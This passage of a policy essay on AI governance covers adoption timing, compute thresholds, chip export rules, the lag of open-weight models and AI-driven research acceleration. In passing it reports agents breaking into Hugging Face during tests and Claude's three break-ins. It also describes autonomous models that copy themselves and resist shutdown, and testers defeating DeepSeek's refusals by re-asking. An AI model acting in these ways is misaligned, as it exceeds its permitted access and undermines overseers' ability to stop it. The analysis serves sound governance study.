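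In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the industries that had switched could not go back, and the damage would be between one and five times an industry's output. On these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the estimated probability only to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

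Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly, because its potential damage grows with its capability and because a short delay makes little difference to the total value of future benefits when they are growing quickly. This result holds only when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage would be smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt more.

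In this model, private companies would adopt the new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each use could correct this if the government knew enough to set a separate rate for every industry. Otherwise, the government could keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk had fallen and let the others use it.

The model has serious limits, and its authors list several. They don't know the true values of the main quantities, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. If regulation could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might be best. The model also covers the use of AI, not its development. It assumes that the technology improves at the same rate even if nobody adopts it. But development can cause harm too, as when agents attacked Hugging Face during a developer's own tests. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024)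 instead treats research as the irreversible step, because people who have learnt to build a bomb will always know how.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The most criticized assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether every industry uses AI or none does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, had noted that Arrow and Fisher's original argument also assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead.

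Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms show up only when people use AI. Suppose that adopting AI everywhere brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and does damage of 40 per period. Adoption loses 2 on average in the first period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so society can drop it in the second period if it is. The second period is then worth 7 on average, for a total expected gain of 5. In this example, it makes sense to adopt quickly despite the expected loss in the first period.

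If nobody can reverse the adoption, society is stuck with harmful AI in the second period, which subtracts another 9 on average and turns the gain of 5 into a loss of 4. Gans accepts that irreversibility is a reason for caution, though some early use may still be worthwhile for what people learn from it. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) grants that AI's unintended consequences will probably be hard to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

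Each side is right about some harms. Teachers will not find out how chatbots affect learning until students use them, but before a laboratory gives outsiders access to a model, it can test whether the model can attack a power grid. The tests also have to be safe, and the Hugging Face incident showed that they may not be.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator either allows the release or has the system withdrawn. They find that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each believes.

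In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period. Scaling up reveals something about the danger but is irreversible, while waiting can also reveal something but delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit protects best against the worst case. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up given only its own information, forbids anything faster, and revises the limit as it learns more. It should let the company go slower, because a company eager to expand would hold back only for a good reason.

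The regulator would also have no reason to abandon a speed limit like this later, which matters because companies might otherwise expect the regulator to give in. But the proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far a company has gone and stop it from going further, and neither is easy with AI.

Delay may also give researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how long this would take. In the model, a laboratory has to keep the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control below a ceiling, and it can finish at most 12 months late so that a rival does not overtake it. Without protection, the risk from the final AI would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If all of the laboratory's compute went to safety research, that would take about 17 of the 30 months the schedule allows in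 total. The laboratory therefore cannot meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, whose one-percent-a-month risk limit inspired the ceiling. If those judgments are right, doing the safety research first and then catching up could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, while losing 13% of the value of customers' services over five years. The precise figures deserve little trust. A firmer conclusion is that a pause without safety research would mostly postpone the danger, because the laboratory would later take the same risky steps with no better protection.

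### The dispute over evidence

Governments have to make these decisions with much less information than the models assume. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on thin evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm.

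Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for a strong response can weaken even as the evidence improves, because by the time the information is complete, the response may no longer work. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison fits models whose weights have been published better than models their developers can still withdraw.

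In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Science, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue that governments should base policy on evidence and also design policies that produce more of it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and co-authors warn that demands for a high standard of evidence can be used to delay regulation, as they were with tobacco and fossil fuel companies.

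These two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both would have governments help find the evidence. They leave open who should have to prove what in the meantime. If regulators have to prove that a model is dangerous, they depend on companies that hold most of the relevant information and may not have examined it. Anthropic, for example, had records of Claude's three break-ins but did not know about the break-ins until it searched its test runs. Hinton's proposal for an agency like the FDA would put the burden on the companies instead. That would make the regulators' task easier, but it could delay useful models for a long time if nobody knows how to prove that they are safe.

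One compromise is to agree in advance on what evidence will lead to action. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest conditional rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model showing a dangerous ability in a test. Kolt and colleagues observe that the main AI frameworks can be updated but don't specify what information would lead to an update. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because no list can cover every surprise. A conditional rule also needs someone competent to notice when its condition has been met.

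Some ways of paying for that competence reward it poorly. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators. If regulators earn a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, a good regulator has fewer bounties to collect, because companies behave better when they know that a regulator is good at detection. In the model, it works better to pay regulators all the time, except when they miss something they should have caught. In the worked example, this is a way of raising q.

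### The case that it is too early

Many critics of early regulation accept that AI carries risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* and later writing, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience means helping society withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A power company that strengthens its defences is better protected against both human criminals and AI agents, so the money is not wasted if the worst predictions about AI are wrong. A ban on a type of model doesn't protect against other threats in this way, and it also takes away the model's benefits.

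Early rules can also target the wrong thing. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Their AI example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had passed, changing the threshold would have required a new law.

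A bad rule can last a long time and do a lot of damage. Winter and Bullock say that heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably kept people dependent on dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. They add that advanced AI might help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so holding it back could raise the risk of catastrophe. It is also unclear whether restraint in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing AI. They also point out that new technologies have usually, though not always, been good for society in the long run.

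This is a strong case against detailed rules for technology that nobody understands yet, but a weaker one against early action in general. SB 1047's limit would have missed DeepSeek's model, though it would presumably still have covered the most expensive American ones. A regulator with the power to adjust the limit, which Winter and Bullock themselves recommend, could have corrected it far more quickly than a legislature. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in 2024 for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). The experts broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical detail. The panel was small and included very few people from industry.

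The good record of past technologies is some evidence of how likely AI is to be harmful, but little evidence of how bad the harm could be, because everyone who looks back on that record belongs to a society that survived. Resilience, similarly, works only for harms that leave people able to recover, unlike the AI takeover that Christiano fears.

Forecasts of slow progress can also be wrong. Kolt and colleagues recall that the mathematician Terence Tao expected FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved more than 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved 2%. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as well as of disaster.

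Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later, through reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protection and government testing. They argue that this would barely slow the companies. For example, an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They say the spending would be justified even with a 95% chance that it was wasted. But the same reasoning could justify almost any expensive precaution, so it doesn't help a government choose between them.

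Winter and Bullock's plan is the middle course in the worked example, so it depends on a warning coming in time. They accept that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so they want to start now. If AI spreads as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there is probably time for this. If Hinton is right that lawmakers have a year or two, much of the new capacity would not be ready, and a government that took his fears seriously would have to impose some restraint while it was still hiring inspectors.

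## Which developments cannot be undone

Waiting for a warning makes sense only if governments can still act on it when it comes. Peter Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that they could lose this ability, which is perhaps the strongest version of the claim that governments are losing control. He thinks major governments could still stop frontier AI development if they decided it had become too dangerous, but that several trends would remove this option if nobody intervened.

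### What governments would need

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, starts from a plan he had already drawn up with colleagues there, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.). Under this plan, states forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, the training threshold. They move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into data centres where monitors can check that nobody is using them for forbidden training, and they track new chips from the factory to make sure they go only to these data centres. They also restrict research that would make the threshold useless, such as work on reaching the same capability with less compute. Each state lets the others verify all this. People can keep using existing models.

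The plan is meant to stop anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses this term for any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition. Others may disagree, since companies already use their models for AI research and he does not say how much help counts as substantial.

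### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that would undermine the plan, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new chip production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
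| Training threshold | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of one; release of autonomous models | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or wants more of it; geopolitical changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters or punishes violations |

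Algorithmic progress lets engineers reach the same capability with less compute. Barnett doesn't explain why this is almost impossible to reverse, but presumably it is because nobody can make engineers forget a method they have learnt.

The same applies to a new way of building AI that needs so little compute that a threshold no longer stops anyone. Barnett groups this with inference scaling, in which a model gets better results by running for longer on each problem. If running a permitted model for longer made it dangerous, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

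A company that deletes a dangerous model it has trained cannot prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Training places many copies of the weights on many chips, and engineers save more along the way. An insider could also have taken a copy before monitoring began. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

If a company publishes a model's weights or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can run the model on a cluster too small for governments to monitor. Authorities might still intervene if only a few people had the weights, but they could hardly confirm that those people had made no further copies.

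An autonomous model would be even harder to stop. Barnett has in mind a system that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He cites a report by RAND, an American think tank, that explores countermeasures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. Even these might fail, he says, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

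The ratings are Barnett's own judgement, and he gives no method for them. But they show why the order of events matters. All three kinds of dangerous model are in the "almost impossible" column, and none of the political obstacles is. Governments could therefore agree on restraint too late for it to be technically feasible. Barnett assumes, however, that none of these models exists yet. Of the five developments he considers almost impossible to reverse, only algorithmic progress and inference scaling are clearly under way.

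### Why it is easier to stop training

Barnett's plan focuses on training because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. A small cluster of GPUs can run the finished model.

Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips can sustain perhaps 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it would need about 60 years to do the training. But the server has about 1.1 terabytes (TB) of memory, and the weights of the top open models take up around 1 TB, according to Barnett, so the server could load a model of that size and start answering questions the same day.

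A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. To prevent training, a government has to watch a limited number of very large sites, but to contain a finished model, it would have to watch every server that could run it and every way of moving a file.

This contrast is strongest when one running copy is enough to do harm. Some harms require many copies or long running times, so the attacker needs more hardware. Barnett grants that if inference scaling becomes dangerous only with a lot of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments would already be monitoring. He also notes that training and inference differ sharply under the current way of building AI, and that this difference may shrink.

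### How a training threshold wears out

A threshold counts operations, but what a government cares about is capability, and the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of k is:

years = ln(k) / ln(r)

Suppose training a dangerous model today would take 10²⁷ operations, which would occupy roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months. Suppose also that the government bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations and doesn't monitor clusters of fewer than about 320 chips, which can perform 10²⁴ operations in the same time. These figures are invented, but the rates come from Barnett, who gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

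If the compute needed to train a given model falls 3-fold a year, it falls 100-fold in 4.2 years, and a company could then train the model without breaking the rule. The government can prevent this by lowering the threshold in time. After 6.3 years the compute needed has fallen 1,000-fold, and somebody could train the model on a cluster that no inspector visits. The government would then have to find and monitor much smaller clusters, which is more intrusive and much harder. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, these two reductions take 1.1 and 1.7 years.

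Neither rate is well established. The lower one comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher one comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and also covers later training. For each level of capability, its author drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any before. The average slope, using weights the author chose, is 60-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold. The author forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

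Other estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds about 1.6-fold for better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds that the error bars in the literature together span 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says it might change from day to day.

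| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years for a 100-fold fall | Years for a 1,000-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 3-fold | Low end of Barnett's range | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | Forecast from MIRI | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | High end of Barnett's range | 1.1 | 1.7 |

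The main problem is a lack of data, because companies often keep their training compute secret. The result also depends heavily on which models a researcher compares, and two comparisons using Epoch AI's figures give very different rates. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 had in March 2023, with about a sixth of the compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and took an estimated 86 times as much compute. This implies a fall of more than 3,000-fold a year, probably because xAI used its compute inefficiently or because the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI labels speculative, is wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also warns that a careless comparison can yield the equivalent of a five-fold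 gain every month.

Whatever the rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, although the two models scored almost the same.

The measured gains may also depend on growing compute, in which case a cap on compute would slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. To get the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10¹⁵ operations and a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶. The same invention therefore saved a larger share of compute in larger runs, so as companies scaled up, they seemed to be constantly finding new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute.

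If that is right, the simple formula overstates how quickly a few hundred chips would become enough to train a dangerous model, because small runs benefit less from the best methods. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate from there to 10²³. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress.

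Part of that better data comes from other models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and Ho gives an early example in which the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities with 3% of the compute. Developers can therefore use much less compute to match a capability that another model already has. Distillation helps less with a new capability, because there is no larger model to learn it from. An effective threshold would prevent anyone from building a larger model with dangerous capabilities, so rates measured on models that were catching up probably exaggerate how soon developers could build the first dangerous model below the threshold.

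Barnett says that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. His "few months" seems to assume either fast progress or a narrow safety margin, because on the slower estimates a threshold with a wide margin would last for years without such restrictions. He is right that the threshold would eventually fail without some restrictions, since the requirement keeps falling on every estimate.

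### How long closed models stay ahead

Companies already publish model weights regularly, and this cannot be undone. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking the best open-weight model available on each day from January to late May 2026 and finding the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

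The true lag may be longer. Closed companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face's staff used to investigate the break-in that month. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack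 on a company network with no active defenders, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI estimates that the full attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

It is uncertain whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that puts the lag at six to seven months on cyber tasks, based on the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and CAISI, reaches a similar conclusion about another leading open-weight model. UK AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

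All these estimates are in months, however. If they hold, a company's filters and account bans on its closed model keep a given capability away from attackers for about half a year, unless the developers of open-weight models withhold theirs. UK AISI's testers got past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, just by asking again. A long run of their simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's.

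### Who holds the chips

Governments are still in a good position on hardware. A few factories make almost all high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for specialized memory and for the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Barnett notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this concentration is unlikely to change soon. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold.

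Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data don't cover every owner, but they show a trend towards more concentration, which makes chips easier to monitor.

Barnett is concerned about the absolute number of chips elsewhere. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s in January. If governments tracked 99% of that, the untracked 1% would still equal 150,000 H100s. By Barnett's figures, this is enough for a frontier training run, if someone could gather the chips in one place or make them work together across sites.

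Both frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on distributed training, in which scattered chips work together to train a model. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for the data traffic that distributed training would produce, or have intelligence agencies look for it. He admits that competent adversaries might hide the traffic.

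Smugglers add to the number of untracked chips and leave few records for estimating how many. The most prominent case in late 2026 involved Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed helped provide restricted chips to China. The US Commerce Department investigated the company for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them.

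Legal sales could spread more chips than smuggling does. Lau and colleagues also report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. If the sales went ahead, Chinese buyers would receive several times as many chips as a frontier training run needs.

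### The American chip rules of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a gap in its export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips had been renting them in data centres outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

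Linked data centres count as one site under the limit. Chips already installed can come under the rule if the data centre starts renting them to a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence.

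Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because officials see a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. The rule abolishes the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will consider licences to serve restricted companies case by case, so the effect will depend on how many they grant.

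At the speeds assumed above, a limit of 750 chips would still leave enough H100s to train a model like Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. The rule also differs from Barnett's plan, which concerns what anyone, including American companies, uses the chips for. The rule concerns who may use them, so a supplier that follows it will know who its customer's customers are, but not whether they are training a frontier model.

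Even so, the rule requires some of the record-keeping that a later monitoring system would need. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Barnett would go further and have governments require a tamper-resistant location device on every new AI chip, without which the chip would not run. The controls could also backfire, because Chinese firms that cannot rent American chips have more reason to buy Chinese ones. If China's chip industry grows, chipmaking will become less concentrated.

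### How far the argument goes

Barnett's institute, MIRI, favours a halt. He and Scher explained why in an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), where they wrote that they believe the default course of AI development has a high likelihood of ending in catastrophe, including human extinction. Much of his account of chips and weights rests on outside work that others can check, and his views don't make it wrong. But they are a reason to look carefully at his choices where the evidence leaves room for judgement. For example, the 60-fold rate at the top of his range comes from MIRI and is three times what its author expected. *The Closing Window* is also a workshop paper, so it has probably had less scrutiny than a journal article.

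The more important limit is that Barnett writes about restraint, meaning the power to slow, steer or halt development with high confidence that nobody is cheating. He says that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much lower assurance, and that comprehensive monitoring of training may not matter in a system built on legal liability or companies' safety reports. A court can hold a company responsible for what its product does even if similar models are available for download. A hospital regulator can forbid the use of an untested model for diagnosis, whoever trained it. These rules bind organisations that have something to lose, but they do little against a criminal with a copy of the weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* is right that no laboratory can enforce a guardrail on such a copy.

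Defence doesn't depend on recovering the weights either. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same capability without safeguards. This helps only if repairs reach users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten that delay by shipping its fixes sooner, without any government having to recall a model.

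Nobody can say when it will be too late to restrain advanced AI. Barnett concedes that there are no clear points of no return. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, and governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. He concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable for losses that nobody can reverse, but the same uncertainty means that nobody can confidently claim the deadline is 2027 or has already passed.

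It also leaves open how much to give up for the sake of caution. Barnett responds by recommending steps that he thinks would require giving up little compared with a halt. He wants governments to locate the chips, keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require companies to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and share information with rivals. Most of these steps would be useful even without a halt, because governments also need to know about chips and incidents to enforce export rules or investigate accidents.

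Barnett's proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips has a clearer downside. These buyers would instead rent chips from large cloud companies, which would keep the hardware easy to find. But a university or hospital that rents its computing could no longer keep sensitive data entirely on its own machines, and the cloud companies would gain more power over who can do AI research.

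## Whether law can keep pace with AI

Most of the steps Barnett recommends would need new rules, but law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which is known as the pacing problem. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that this problem compounds the Collingridge dilemma. Even after legislators learn what a technology does, they need time to write and pass a law, and the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

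The main American AI bill of 2026 has moved slowly. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they split it up because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the part on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. By mid-September none of the pieces had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

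### How far AI moves while legislators debate

The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving is METR's time horizon. Researchers estimate how long each task in a set takes a human expert, have AI models attempt the same tasks, and calculate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide enough range. The shortest tasks are single steps in software development that take a few seconds, and the longest are research problems that take an expert eight hours or more.

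If the time horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t/d)

METR's first estimate of d was seven months, but more recent estimates are closer to four.

| Time that a rule takes | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 4% |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
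| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |

Suppose the best model can do one-hour tasks when a legislator starts drafting a bill. If the bill takes 18 months to pass, the best model by then will be able to do six-hour tasks, or 23-hour tasks on the faster trend.

The recent measurements behind these trends are uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test the newest models properly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd uses Claude Mythos's scores on other tests to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours, but METR cannot confirm this with its current tasks, the longest of which takes 30 hours.

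A model with a time horizon of 23 hours also isn't 23 times as dangerous as one with a time horizon of one hour, and most work outside software is messier than METR's tasks. The table is best read as a measure of how different the models may be from the ones legislators had in mind.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The table assumes a steady trend, but the trend would get steeper if AI models helped researchers build better models faster. In late 2026 there was fairly good evidence that they did. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between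 March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

The main evidence of this acceleration is an index that Anthropic calculates from many tests. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

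The estimate depends on how the scores are analysed. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that different methods put it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends largely on unreleased models. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

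Employees' impressions are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight because people had answered quickly and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eight-fold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, but cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity, not quality.

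OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could complete by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The gains were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans remain central to the work.

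Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion about Anthropic. The company had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave legislators relying on the judgement of one small organisation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free use of their models.

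Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, and a factor of two is plausible. Doubling the pace would matter a great deal to legislators because it squares the growth over any given period, so six-fold growth over 18 months would become about 35-fold. This is only an illustration, since METR's finding is about one company and a different index, and the four-month estimates probably already include some of the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that forecast.

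### Rules that can adjust without a new law

A law can still work after technology changes. Fraud, for example, is still illegal when an AI agent commits it. A rule falls behind when it depends on a detail that engineers keep changing, such as the cost of training a dangerous model. Drafters have several ways to deal with this.

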